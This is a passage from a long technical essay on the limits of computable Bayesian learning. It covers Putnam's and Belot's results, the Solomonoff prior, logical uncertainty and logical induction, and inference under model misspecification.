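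This is the closest thing to a universal computable learner, but it may keep making occasional mistakes forever. No computable predictor, total or partial, makes only finitely many mistakes on every computable sequence. If one did, we could repeatedly extend the data to a point where it makes a prediction and then add the opposite symbol, which would produce a computable sequence on which it makes infinitely many mistakes.

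Learning by enumeration can't match Podnieks's method. If the list contains a sequence for every possible opening string, the learner always makes a prediction, and Putnam's argument shows that on some sequence all its predictions are wrong. If no sequence on the list begins with a certain string, the learner makes no more predictions once it has seen that string. Belot notes that enumeration is as good as any total predictor, but searching for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data severely restricts what a computer can learn.

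### What a computable Bayesian can match

Bayesian agents also give probabilities, so their learning can be defined in more than one way. The demanding definition requires the agent's probability for the true next symbol to approach one. Belot proves that some computable prior meets this standard on every sequence in a class if and only if some total predictor learns every sequence in the class. Therefore, no computable Bayesian can become confident of the true next symbol on all the self-describing sequences.

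The proof turns the agent into a total predictor by comparing its probability for 0 with a threshold. If the two numbers are equal, this comparison can run forever, because calculating more digits never separates them. Belot constructs a threshold that differs from the agent's first possible forecast in one digit, from the next in another digit, and so on through all possible strings of data, so every comparison ends. Once the agent is nearly certain of each next symbol, its forecasts fall on the correct side of the threshold, and the total predictor is also right.

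The weaker version only requires the true symbol to get a probability above one half. By this standard, Bayesian agents can match every computable learner. Given any predictor, total or partial, Belot builds a computable prior whose forecasts favor whichever symbol the predictor chooses. The probability of 0 starts at one half. If the predictor outputs "0" after $k$ stages, the probability rises by $1/10^{k+1}$, and if it outputs "1", the probability falls by the same amount. For example, an output of "0" after five stages gives 0.500001. If the predictor never outputs anything, the probability remains one half. The agent can calculate its forecast to any accuracy without finding out whether the predictor will ever produce an output, since a late output would barely change the forecast.

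Such an agent is not much use except for bets at even odds. None of its forecasts exceeds 0.51, so its logarithmic loss is at least 0.97 bits per symbol, almost the 1 bit it would lose by always forecasting 0.5. It would refuse to buy a 52-cent ticket that pays a dollar if its next prediction is correct, even after a million correct predictions in a row.

A better construction could not remove this weakness entirely. Suppose that on every sequence in some class, a computable Bayesian eventually always gives the true symbol a probability above one half, and only finitely many of its forecasts fall within some fixed distance of one half, say 0.01. Belot shows that a total predictor could then learn the whole class. A Bayesian agent that learns more than total predictors can must therefore, on some sequences, keep making forecasts arbitrarily close to one half, however much data it has.

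An agent that knows a program is producing its data would naturally give the computable sequences a total probability of one, which makes its prior a weighted list of individual sequences. Belot proves that no agent with a computable prior of this kind can learn all the self-describing sequences, even by the weaker standard. The agent learns every sequence on its list, and the list must include a continuation of every possible opening. An opponent in the game can therefore always extend the data until the agent favors one symbol, and then add the other. An agent with a computable prior can learn all the self-describing sequences only if it gives some probability to uncomputable data, which it knows it will never see.

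The table gives the results for computable learners. A missing prediction also counts as an error, as does the first Bayesian agent's failure to be nearly certain of the true symbol.

| Computable learner | Finitely many errors on every computable sequence? | Error rate tending to zero on every computable sequence? | Finitely many errors on every self-describing sequence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total predictor | No | No | No |
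| Learner by enumeration | No | No | No |
| Partial predictor | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bayesian that must approach certainty | No | No | No |
| Bayesian that must only exceed one half | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same, with probability one on computable sequences | No | Unknown | No |

Belot suspects that the unknown entry is also "no", and expects many Bayesians to find these results unsettling. Bayesians can reasonably reply that someone who has to act by noon can't wait for a partial predictor that may never answer, and that a forecast near one half is the Bayesian counterpart of having no answer yet. However, when a partial predictor does answer, it answers definitely, while the Bayesian agent that copies it remains almost undecided.

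### Does the Solomonoff prior escape?

The most direct way to learn every computable pattern is to mix all the computable probability distributions, giving each a positive weight. The mixture converges on every computable process, so it meets Putnam's first condition. But it fails the second because, as Sterkenburg points out in *Solomonoff Induction*, it is not itself computable.

The Solomonoff prior looks like a subtler solution. It also includes programs that stop printing partway, which has the same advantage as moving from total to partial predictors. A program can list this larger class, and some of its members, including the Solomonoff prior itself, are universal for it. A universal member gives every string at least some fixed fraction of the probability that any other member gives it. A program can approach the prior's values from below, so the prior would meet both of Putnam's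 conditions if that were close enough to computing them.

But an agent predicts with ratios of these values, and Sterkenburg uses Putnam's argument to show that no program can approach the ratios from below. If one could, we could write 1s until it established that the probability of another 1 was above one half, which must eventually happen because the Solomonoff prior learns the sequence of all 1s. We could then write a 0 and repeat the procedure forever. The resulting sequence is computable, but the prior gives 1 a probability above one half just before each 0, which contradicts its convergence on every computable sequence.

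The predictions are still limit-computable, so one could accept every limit-computable predictor as a possible method. The Solomonoff prior would not be the best of them, because with a halting oracle the original construction produces a limit-computable sequence that the prior never learns. The same happens at every higher level of the arithmetical hierarchy. Sterkenburg concludes that "Putnam's argument stands".

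An agent that approximates the Solomonoff prior gives up universality instead. To make a prediction, it has to stop approximating at some point. If a program determines when to stop, the whole procedure is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program could determine this, the agent still relies on something uncomputable. Neth adds that two computable approximations may each rule out a sequence that the other allows, so they are not guaranteed ever to agree. By a theorem of Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, an agent using one of them may have to give positive probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as both are updated on the same data.

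Putnam thought that scientists could avoid this problem in a way that Carnap's machine could not. They consider hypotheses in the order people propose them and accept the first that fits the data. If anyone ever proposes the true one, scientists will eventually settle on it. This drops the assumption that the method is self-contained, because the hypotheses come from outside it, and no program could supply every computable one. Sterkenburg, building on work by Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour, replies that a Bayesian can also take hypotheses from outside. For every computable hypothesis, there is a computable Bayesian agent that includes it and will learn it if it is true. Putnam's argument is therefore no reason to prefer some other computable method to a Bayesian one.

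Carnap replied that a learner should have to detect only laws in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it, rather than every computable pattern. Putnam had wanted a learner to detect, for example, that the objects at prime-numbered positions are red, and Carnap answered that no physicist would take such a law seriously. A program can list all the fixed patterns of Carnap's kind, so by Belot's theorem a computable Bayesian can learn every one of them and become confident too. Laplace's rule fails even this easier test, because it can't learn the alternating sequence, in which each symbol depends only on the previous one.

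Any real agent has to accept a restriction of this sort, though not necessarily Carnap's. Sterkenburg advises giving up the attempt to approximate universal prediction and thinking hard about which assumptions a learning algorithm makes and when they are appropriate. A Bayesian agent's assumptions are in its prior, and more computing power cannot show whether they fit the world.

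## What happens when an agent does not know all the consequences of its beliefs?

Putnam's argument concerns data that an agent has not yet seen, but a real agent is also uncertain about things that already follow from what it knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a computer whose program we know. We may be unsure what it will print because its input depends on a coin toss we did not see. Or we may know that it works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, but not have done the calculation ourselves. We could resolve the second uncertainty just by thinking, but not the first. Bayes' rule can handle uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit, because probability theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that an agent already knows everything that follows from its beliefs.

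### Why every theorem has probability 1

A basic law of probability is that if $A$ implies $B$, then $P(A) \le P(B)$. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then the axioms of arithmetic imply this, just as they imply that 1 + 1 = 2, so an agent that is certain of the axioms must also be certain of the digit.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi reaches the same conclusion in *Bayesianism in Math* (2021) by asking what the probabilities would be about. An agent that spreads probability over mathematics needs a set of possible mathematical worlds, in each of which the axioms hold and every proposition is either true or false. A theorem is true in all of them, so its probability is 1. Nobody proved Fermat's last theorem until 1994, but an ideal Bayesian agent would have been certain of it all along. If the axioms leave a proposition open, its probability can lie between 0 and 1, but learning a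 theorem can't change it, because the theorem already had probability 1. The agent can't avoid these problems by giving probabilities only to propositions that are easy to deduce, an option Shalizi considers. Propositions with probabilities must keep having them when combined by "and", "or" and "not", and long chains of such steps eventually include the hard theorems.

The Dutch book argument sets the same impossible standard, by which everyone who hasn't worked out the digits of π is irrational. The philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that a bookie only has to know one logical fact that the agent doesn't to be sure of a profit. For example, an agent who hasn't calculated a certain digit of π might charge 10 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7. If it is, anyone who has done the calculation can buy the ticket and be sure of a 90-cent profit.

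Philosophers have tried to relax the standard since at least 1950, when the statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem. In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed holding people only to the logic they know, so that $P(A)$ must not exceed $P(B)$ once they have realised that $A$ implies $B$. Daniel Garber's 1983 answer to the problem of old evidence treated "the theory implies the observation" as one more sentence that an agent could be unsure of. Garber's agent still knows all of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", but it has to discover other implications. One rule connects these implications to its other beliefs. If the agent is certain of $A$ and certain that $A$ implies $B$, it must be certain of $B$.

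According to Garrabrant and colleagues, Eells found flaws in both proposals. They themselves object that relaxing the law in this way leaves open what an agent should believe before it finds a proof. An agent could be 90% sure, for no reason, that some distant digit of π is a 9, and it would break no rule until someone calculated the digit.

### Why no program can be coherent with arithmetic

A powerful enough computer could know all the consequences of its beliefs about some simple subjects, but not about arithmetic. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, can describe any computer program and prove the result of any computation that finishes. To be coherent with arithmetic, an agent must give probability 1 to every theorem and 0 to every sentence that the axioms refute. When two sentences are mutually exclusive, the probability it gives to one or the other being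 true must equal the sum of their probabilities.

No program can meet even the first of these requirements. If one could, we could build a sorter that calculates the probability of any sentence to within a quarter and prints "yes" if the result is above one half and "no" otherwise. The sorter would always finish, and it would print "yes" for every theorem and "no" for every refutable sentence. We could then write a program $q$ that gives the sorter the sentence "$q$ prints 0" and prints 1 if the sorter prints "yes" and 0 if it prints "no". (A standard theorem allows a program to refer to its own text.) If the sorter prints "yes", $q$ prints 1. Arithmetic can prove this and so refute the sentence, which means the sorter should have printed "no". If the sorter prints "no", $q$ prints 0, so the sentence is a theorem and the sorter should have printed "yes". The sorter therefore can't exist,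 and neither can the computable probabilities it was built from. As with the environment that runs a copy of AIXI, a faster machine would not help.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, ask how far beyond computable such probabilities have to be. The answer depends on how an agent treats claims about infinitely many things. Under a natural rule that Haim Gaifman introduced in 1964, the probability that every number has some property is the limit, as $n$ grows, of the probability that the first $n$ numbers all have it. The rule seems harmless, because if "all swans are white" means that the first swan is white, the second is white and so on, its probability should depend on those of its instances.

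In arithmetic, however, Gaifman's condition gives an agent far more than knowledge of the theorems. Take a true claim about all numbers whose individual cases can be checked by calculation. Each case is a theorem and has probability 1, so the first $n$ cases together have probability 1 for every $n$. The condition then requires the general claim to have probability 1, whether or not it has a proof. Kurt Gödel showed that some such claims are true but unprovable, including the claim that the axioms never lead to a contradiction. Mercier and colleagues repeat the argument for more and more complicated sentences until every truth of arithmetic has probability 1 and every falsehood has probability 0.

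Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can pick out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. Therefore no such formula can define these probabilities either, so they lie above every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. AIXI is at level 4 at most, but no finite stack of halting oracles could compute these probabilities.

Dropping Gaifman's condition isn't enough by itself. Mercier and colleagues prove that the condition follows if every world the agent considers contains only the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Gaifman and Marc Snir made this assumption, which is also natural, in their 1982 framework. They knew that the full set of probabilities would be undefinable, and suggested that defining the probabilities of simple empirical sentences, such as "the fiftieth swan is white", was enough. Mercier and colleagues reply that this defeats the purpose of including arithmetic,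 which was to let the agent reason about hypotheses that need mathematics to state.

Their own weakening requires certainty only about what the axioms prove, and it allows worlds with extra, non-standard numbers. Some priors of this kind are limit-computable. A program can go through all sentences in a fixed order and keep each one unless the axioms and the sentences already kept refute it. It can't always tell that no refutation exists, but it can assume so and revise its choices if it finds one. Each choice eventually stops changing. An agent certain of everything on the final list could never learn anything, so Mercier and colleagues average several lists that start from different empirical claims. Observations can then shift weight from one list to another.

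They consider this prior useless in practice. Statisticians also rely on methods that are only guaranteed to work in the long run, but they usually know how fast those methods improve. With a limit-computable prior, they wouldn't know whether the current estimate was too high or too low. The prior also can't be improved much. A program can approach the Solomonoff prior from below, but Mercier and colleagues prove that no program can do this for a prior that is coherent with arithmetic. The probabilities of a sentence and its negation sum to one, so a lower bound on one gives an upper bound on the other. Approaching both from below would therefore make the prior computable, which is impossible.

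### Misleading an agent with true theorems

Like a human mathematician, a Bayesian agent could start out without knowing all the theorems. It would give unproved sentences intermediate probabilities, treat each newly proved theorem as an observation, and update on it by Bayes' rule. Suppose that the agent's probabilities are computable, obey propositional logic and are never 0 for a theorem. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Abram Demski presents a proof, due mainly to Scott Garrabrant, that anyone who chooses the order in which such an agent sees theorems can push its beliefs up or down at will without telling it anything false.

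Let $x$ be a sentence that the agent considers as likely as not, so $P(x) = 1/2$. Let $t$ be a theorem that the agent doesn't yet recognise, with $P(t \mid x) = 1/2$. Since $t$ is a theorem, "$x$ implies $t$" is also a theorem, whether or not $x$ is true. It could only be false if $x$ were true and $t$ false, and the agent gives this a probability of 1/4. Learning "$x$ implies $t$" eliminates that quarter. Of the remaining three quarters, $x$ accounts for one, so its probability drops to 1/3 and its odds fall from 1 to 1 to 1 to 2. In general, with an arrow for "implies" and $\neg x$ for "not $x$",

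$$\frac{P(x \mid x \to t)}{P(\neg x \mid x \to t)} = P(t \mid x)\,\frac{P(x)}{P(\neg x)}$$

so each step multiplies the odds by $P(t \mid x)$. Ten steps like this one would leave odds of 1 to 1024.

The agent remains vulnerable because the manipulator never runs out of suitable theorems. Suppose that every theorem had a probability of at least 0.51 given $x$. The negation of a refutable sentence is a theorem, so every refutable sentence would have a probability of at most 0.49. A program could then tell theorems from refutable sentences by calculating these probabilities accurately enough and comparing them with one half. This program would be a sorter, which can't exist, so some theorem must have a probability below 0.51 given $x$. The manipulator can find it by listing proofs and calculating the agent's probabilities. (Demski uses a threshold of exactly one half. The threshold here is slightly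 higher because a program can't always detect when a probability is exactly one half.) After the update, the agent's probabilities are still computable and obey the other conditions, so another suitable theorem exists and the manipulator can repeat the step.

To push the belief in $x$ up, the manipulator lowers the belief in "not $x$" the same way, by finding a theorem that is improbable if $x$ is false and announcing that "not $x$" implies it. Alternating between the two makes the belief swing. If $x$ can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms, the swings can go on forever, coming as close to 0 and 1 as the manipulator likes. Even if $x$ has a proof, the agent can become almost certain that $x$ is false and stay that way until someone shows it the proof.

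Something similar happens to people. The Banach–Tarski theorem shows that if the axiom of choice is true, a ball can be cut into a few pieces that fit together into two balls of the same size as the original. Demski notes that learning this may make someone doubt the axiom. That can be reasonable, because an unexpected consequence rules out some of the ways a claim could have been true. The manipulator exploits this by announcing that $x$ implies $t$ without revealing that $t$ is true, which it also knows. If $t$ was as probable without $x$ as with it, then telling the agent $t$ too would bring $P(x)$ back to 1/2.

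The attack also works with theorems that each lower the odds by less than half, as Demski explains in *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*. If each lowered them by only a tenth, 66 theorems would lower the odds more than ten halvings would. Updating on the fact that a sentence is provable, rather than on the sentence itself, changes which beliefs the manipulator can move but doesn't prevent the attack.

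An agent with a faster computer can recognise more theorems in advance, but the proof applies to every computable prior. Demski hoped to find a prior that nobody could manipulate without more computing power than the agent had, but thought this unlikely. Even without a hostile teacher, an agent that chooses which proofs to look for might mislead itself.

### Eisenstat's prior over announcements

If someone takes coloured balls from a pit and shows them to you one at a time, what you should conclude about the colours depends on whether they pick at random or choose which balls to show. A colleague at MIRI told Demski that the manipulated agent, on learning that a sentence is true, ignores how it came to hear of it, which is like ignoring how the balls were picked. Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that avoids this mistake.

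The construction starts with a fixed distribution $\mu$ that gives every sentence a positive probability. The agent imagines drawing sentences from $\mu$ one at a time, discarding any that contradicts the earlier ones by propositional logic alone. The probability of a sentence $x$ is the probability that it appears in the resulting infinite sequence. Demski had used this procedure before, and Eisenstat's idea was to treat the sequence as the order in which the agent receives sentences from the world. When the agent sees its fifth proof, of a sentence $s$, it updates on "the fifth sentence received is $s$" rather than on "$s$ is true".

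To find its new beliefs, the agent treats the announcements so far as the start of the sequence and imagines the draws continuing from there. This is an ordinary application of Bayes' rule, but it has the unusual effect that past announcements matter only because they rule out some continuations.

Each belief now has a floor and a ceiling. As long as the announcements haven't settled $x$, the next draw could be $x$ itself. The probability of this is at least $\mu(x)$, since discarding contradictory sentences only leaves more room for the others. The next draw could also be the negation of $x$. Therefore, whatever the announcements have been,

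$$\mu(x) \;\le\; P(x) \;\le\; 1 - \mu(\neg x)$$

To compare the two ways of updating, suppose $\mu$ is spread evenly over 22 sentences, namely $x$, ten theorems $t_1$ to $t_{10}$, and their negations, with a negligible amount left for everything else. At first the agent gives each of the 22 a probability of one half and treats $x$ and the theorems as independent. The manipulator then announces that $x$ implies $t_1$, that $x$ implies $t_2$, and so on.

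| Implications announced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $P(x)$, updating on truth | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| $P(x)$, updating on announcements | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

Eisenstat's agent is still misled, because the announcements aren't real evidence against $x$, but its belief in $x$ can't fall below 1/22 (about 0.045), however long the manipulator continues.

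The beliefs also converge. A reader of Demski's essay posted a short version of the proof. It takes a finite set of sentences, including $x$ and its negation, so large that all the sentences outside it together have less than a hundredth of the probability of $x$ under $\mu$. With over 99% probability, the agent's imagined draws will reach $x$ before any sentence outside the set. Reaching $x$ settles it, because the agent either adds it to the sequence or discards it as already refuted. To within one percentage point, the agent's belief in $x$ therefore depends only on which combinations of truth values the announcements still allow for the sentences in the set. A set of $k$ sentences has at most $2^k$ combinations, and announcements can only eliminate them. After the last elimination, the belief never moves by more than a percentage point. The same argument works for any smaller margin,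 with a larger set.

The agent's final beliefs depend on which sentences it is eventually told, but not on their order. If it is eventually told every theorem of arithmetic, its beliefs converge to a distribution that is coherent with arithmetic. At every finite stage the agent can calculate its beliefs to any accuracy, because it only has to continue the draws until they have almost certainly settled $x$. This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, because the agent's beliefs become coherent with arithmetic only in the limit.

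Eisenstat's agent is therefore Bayesian, computable and safe from unlimited manipulation. However, the floor on a complicated sentence's probability may be extremely low, and the agent can't calculate when a belief has stopped changing. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (Appel, 2018) describes two further limitations. The agent knows all of propositional logic, so it can't be uncertain about a huge logic puzzle built from "and", "or" and "not", even though every known method can take an enormous amount of time to solve one. It also can't learn to trust a reliable source. If a program has printed a million sentences, all of them theorems, a sensible mathematician would expect the next one to be a theorem too. Eisenstat's agent has no hypothesis under which the program is reliable in general.

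An earlier prior of Demski's does have such hypotheses, because it draws whole programs that print endless lists of sentences. But it needs a halting oracle to check those lists for contradictions. Appel thinks any such prior will have a similar problem, since the agent can never be sure that a program won't print $x$ later. Appel proposes instead to draw programs that accept or reject a given list of sentences within a time limit. The agent would discard the programs that rejected the true announcements and use the rest to make predictions. Appel soon noticed that a program might accept every announcement so far and then reject both $x$ and its negation, and left the problem open.

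### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner that sets a price for every sentence each day instead of starting with a prior. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.75. Meanwhile, a theorem prover works through the consequences of some axioms and publishes its results as it goes. The aim is to set sensible prices long before the proofs arrive.

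A set of imaginary traders determines what counts as sensible. A trader is a program that decides each day which shares to buy and sell at the current prices. It must run in polynomial time, meaning that on day $n$ it may take no more steps than some fixed power of $n$. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues measure these gains and losses by valuing the trader's shares in every way that propositional logic allows, given what the prover has published so far.

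For example, suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day. A trader that buys one share a day gains 50 cents per share once the proof is published, so it can gain without limit after risking only a few dollars. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the prover has shown that at least one of two sentences is true but can never show which, and shares in them cost 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost 5 dollars in total and are worth at least 10 dollars.

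The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. Garrabrant and colleagues call any reasoner that meets it a logical inductor. The criterion weakens the rule against Dutch books, which protects an agent from every possible bookie, including one who knows all of mathematics. A logical inductor is protected only from bookies with limited time to think and limited money to lose.

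A program can meet the criterion. To set prices for a single trader, the reasoner looks for prices at which the trader doesn't trade, except perhaps to buy shares that already cost a dollar or sell shares that cost nothing. Such prices must exist if the trader's orders change continuously with the prices, but otherwise they might not. The sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" creates the same problem as the lamp that lights whenever an agent's forecast is below one half. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or above would profit whatever price the reasoner set. A trader whose orders change continuously can't switch from buying to selling without a price in between at which it does neither.

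The reasoner can only approximate these prices, but it can keep the trader's gain on day $n$ below $2^{-n}$ dollars, and so below a dollar in total. It then lists all polynomial-time traders and combines them into a single firm. It gives each trader a budget and scales down the trades of those later in the list, which limits the firm's total losses. If any trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, so the reasoner prevents every trader from exploiting it by setting prices against the firm.

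### What logical inductors guarantee

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many guarantees from the criterion, usually by describing a trader that would get rich if the guarantee failed. Prices converge, because if a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60 forever. The argument doesn't depend on the order in which the prover publishes its results, so nobody can keep a logical inductor's beliefs swinging in the way Demski describes. In the limit, the prices form a probability distribution coherent with the axioms. Theorems cost a dollar, refutable sentences cost nothing, and all other sentences cost something in between.

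The limiting prices can also be used to predict data, if the language includes sentences about observations that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. They give every finite string of data at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the Solomonoff prior gives it. The reverse isn't true, because the limiting prices give positive probability to the set of complete theories of arithmetic, and the Solomonoff prior doesn't.

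The guarantees about learning ahead of proof are more useful, since they address what Eisenstat's prior leaves out. Suppose a fast program prints a theorem every day, but the proofs take longer and longer, so the proof of the hundredth theorem might arrive only after a million days. The price of each theorem on the day it is printed still approaches a dollar as the days go on. The paper compares this to G. H. Hardy, a careful mathematician, coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. If a program always prints 0, 1 or 2 but takes very long to run, the prices of the three possible outputs approach a total of one dollar before anyone knows the answer. And if no fast method can predict the digits of π, the price of "the $n$th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as $n$ grows.

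All of this holds only in the long run. One could set every price to zero on the 23rd day and the reasoner would still be a logical inductor, because no trader can earn unlimited profits from a finite number of bad days. No program can calculate how long the mistakes will last, either. Suppose one could work out, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price would stay that close to a dollar. We could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching at the same time for a proof and for a late day on which the price was too low. One of the two must turn up, because the price of a sentence that isn't a theorem stays a fixed distance below a dollar in the limit. But no program can decide which sentences of arithmetic are theorems. Mercier and colleagues object to their own limit-computable prior on the grounds that nobody can tell how close it is, and this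 objection therefore also applies to a logical inductor's limiting prices.

The algorithm is also very slow. Each day it tries one set of prices after another and tests each set against every combination of truth values for the sentences that the firm trades. With 100 sentences there are $2^{100}$ combinations, and the number of sentences keeps growing. Garrabrant and colleagues don't calculate a total running time, which would depend on how one lists the traders and prices, but they call it "abysmal" and say that the method isn't intended for practical use. The algorithm also spreads its computation over all of mathematics, and a user can't focus it on the one question that a decision depends on.

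Garrabrant and colleagues had to give up Gaifman's condition because no computable procedure can satisfy it and also become coherent in the limit. A logical inductor for arithmetic becomes almost certain that arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction shorter than a million symbols, and the same holds for any length a program can calculate. But it never becomes certain that there is no contradiction at all. This seems like the right attitude for a finite reasoner.

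### Is a logical inductor Bayesian?

Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* calls logical induction the gold standard for logical uncertainty but "not exactly a Bayesian probability distribution". A logical inductor uses traders where a Bayesian agent uses hypotheses about the world, and many of those traders only look for inconsistent prices. It recalculates its prices each day instead of updating them by Bayes' rule, and it has no method of choosing actions.

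On any given day, the prices may break the rules of probability. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a reasoner that hasn't yet learned how "and" works for two sentences, and so prices the second at 1 cent and both together at 12 cents. Dividing the price of both by the price of the second, as the definition of conditional probability requires, makes the first sentence 1,200% likely given the second. The paper caps such values at 100%.

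Defenders of Bayesian reasoning can point out that logical inductors preserve much of it. A logical inductor's prices conditional on a sentence, once capped, form a logical inductor for the axioms plus that sentence, so conditioning still works as a way of learning. In the limit, the prices satisfy the laws of probability, and the logical induction criterion comes from the same concern about sure losses that Ramsey and de Finetti used to justify Bayesian reasoning. A logical inductor can fairly be called an approximation to Bayesian reasoning that becomes exact in the limit.

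That doesn't show that a Bayesian agent only needs a bigger computer, because an agent that updates on theorems as they arrive can be manipulated on any finite computer. Eisenstat's repair keeps Bayes' rule but needs a special prior and can't learn general patterns in mathematics. Logical induction learns those patterns without using Bayes' rule. Demski's concern about abandoning the rule was that an agent that revises its mathematical beliefs in any other way might expect, based on its current beliefs, to do better if it rewrote itself to use Bayes' rule, even if that made it easier to manipulate.

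## What happens when the truth is not among the agent's hypotheses?

An agent that updates on theorems can have mathematical beliefs that swing forever. MIRI attributes this to the agent having no correct hypothesis about arithmetic. An agent's beliefs about a coin can also swing forever, even though it can easily work out what its hypotheses imply. Statisticians call a set of hypotheses misspecified if it leaves out the process that generates the data.

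### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads three times in four and that it lands heads one time in four. It gives each a prior of one half. The coin is in fact fair. Each head triples the odds in favour of "three in four", and each tail divides them by three, so after $h$ heads and $t$ tails

$$\log \frac{P(\text{three in four} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{one in four} \mid \text{data})} = (h - t)\log 3$$

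Each toss raises or lowers $h - t$ by one with equal probability, so $h - t$ follows a symmetric random walk. With probability one, it reaches every integer infinitely often. The agent therefore becomes almost certain of one hypothesis, then of the other, and keeps switching between them forever.

| Heads minus tails | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "three in four" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.996 | 0.99998 |

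A small imbalance between heads and tails is enough to make the agent nearly certain of one hypothesis, and large imbalances are normal. After 10,000 tosses, the agent has a 96% chance of being more than 99% sure of one hypothesis, although both are equally wrong.

The loss bound still holds, so over those 10,000 tosses the agent loses at most one bit more than the better of its two hypotheses. But that hypothesis loses about 12,000 bits, while forecasting one half every time would lose 10,000. The agent also makes bad bets. When it is almost sure of "three in four", it will pay up to 75 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads and is worth only 50 cents. A bookmaker who knows that the coin is fair can keep selling it 74-cent tickets on whichever side it currently favours, and gain about 24 cents a ticket on average. The bookmaker can still have a losing streak, so this isn't a Dutch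 book.

More computing power would not help, since the agent only has to subtract the number of tails from the number of heads. If the agent had a third hypothesis, that the coin is fair, and gave it a prior of even one in a thousand, it would never fall more than about 10 bits behind someone who knew the coin was fair.

### What the agent settles on

The usual measure of how far a hypothesis is from the truth is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how many more bits per observation the hypothesis loses, on average, than the true process. Both hypotheses about the coin have a divergence of 0.21 bits, and because they tie, the agent keeps swinging between them. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set of hypotheses, in effect those closest to the truth. If the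 set has more than one member, the posterior may keep shifting among them.

Ties are unusual, and without one the agent often settles. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which the posterior converges on a single hypothesis even though the model is wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, found conditions under which the posterior concentrates near the closest hypotheses in much larger models. If the coin landed heads 60% of the time, the agent would settle on "three in four" and forecast heads with a probability of 75% for ever, which is 15 percentage points too high. MIRI notes that without realizability, estimates of averages can also be arbitrarily bad, and the agent may misjudge hidden quantities and fail to identify what causes what.

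Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, contrasts a missing hypothesis with a badly chosen prior. In models with finitely many parameters, the prior matters less as data accumulate, but more data generally can't make up for a missing hypothesis. The agent's stated uncertainty also becomes unreliable. With a correct model and plenty of data, a range that the agent considers 95% probable will contain the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. The range no longer contains even the best-fitting value at that rate when the model is wrong.

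Allowing every possible bias rather than two solves the problem for any coin with a fixed bias, but not for every sequence. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives the example of one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. An agent that considers all biases equally likely at first will forecast heads with a probability of about two thirds at the end of each long run of heads, just before an even longer run of tails. By the end of that run, its forecast has dropped to about one third, just before a still longer run of heads. No bias is closest to the truth in the long run, so the agent's forecast never settles. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, said in an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP that one can sometimes prove guarantees for misspecified agents if the environment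 is ergodic, which roughly means that it settles into a stable statistical pattern. Kosoy considers this unrealistic, because most of what interests us happens before the environment settles.

### When the truth has probability zero

An agent can also go wrong when the truth is among its hypotheses, if there are infinitely many of them and each has probability zero. For example, an agent that allows every bias of a coin gives probability zero to the exact value 0.5 and positive probability only to intervals around it. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, explain that the agent's estimates still converge on the truth if there are finitely many possible outcomes, as with coins and dice, and the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth.

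Freedman showed in 1963 that when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, a Bayesian agent can give positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true distribution and still become certain of a different one. In a precise topological sense, this happens for most combinations of a prior and a true distribution. Yet every such agent is certain that it will converge on the truth, because a theorem that Joseph Doob proved in 1948 implies that its prior gives probability zero to the cases where it fails to.

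Bayesians replied that nobody would use a prior like Freedman's, so Diaconis and Freedman looked for failures among priors that practising Bayesians had recommended. In one example, the agent measures a quantity many times and knows only that the measurement errors are distributed symmetrically. It uses a standard prior for unknown distributions. For certain error distributions with three peaks, the agent's estimate doesn't converge on the true value. After many measurements, the estimate is off by roughly a fixed amount, with about an even chance of being too high or too low. The ordinary average of the measurements would have converged on the true value.

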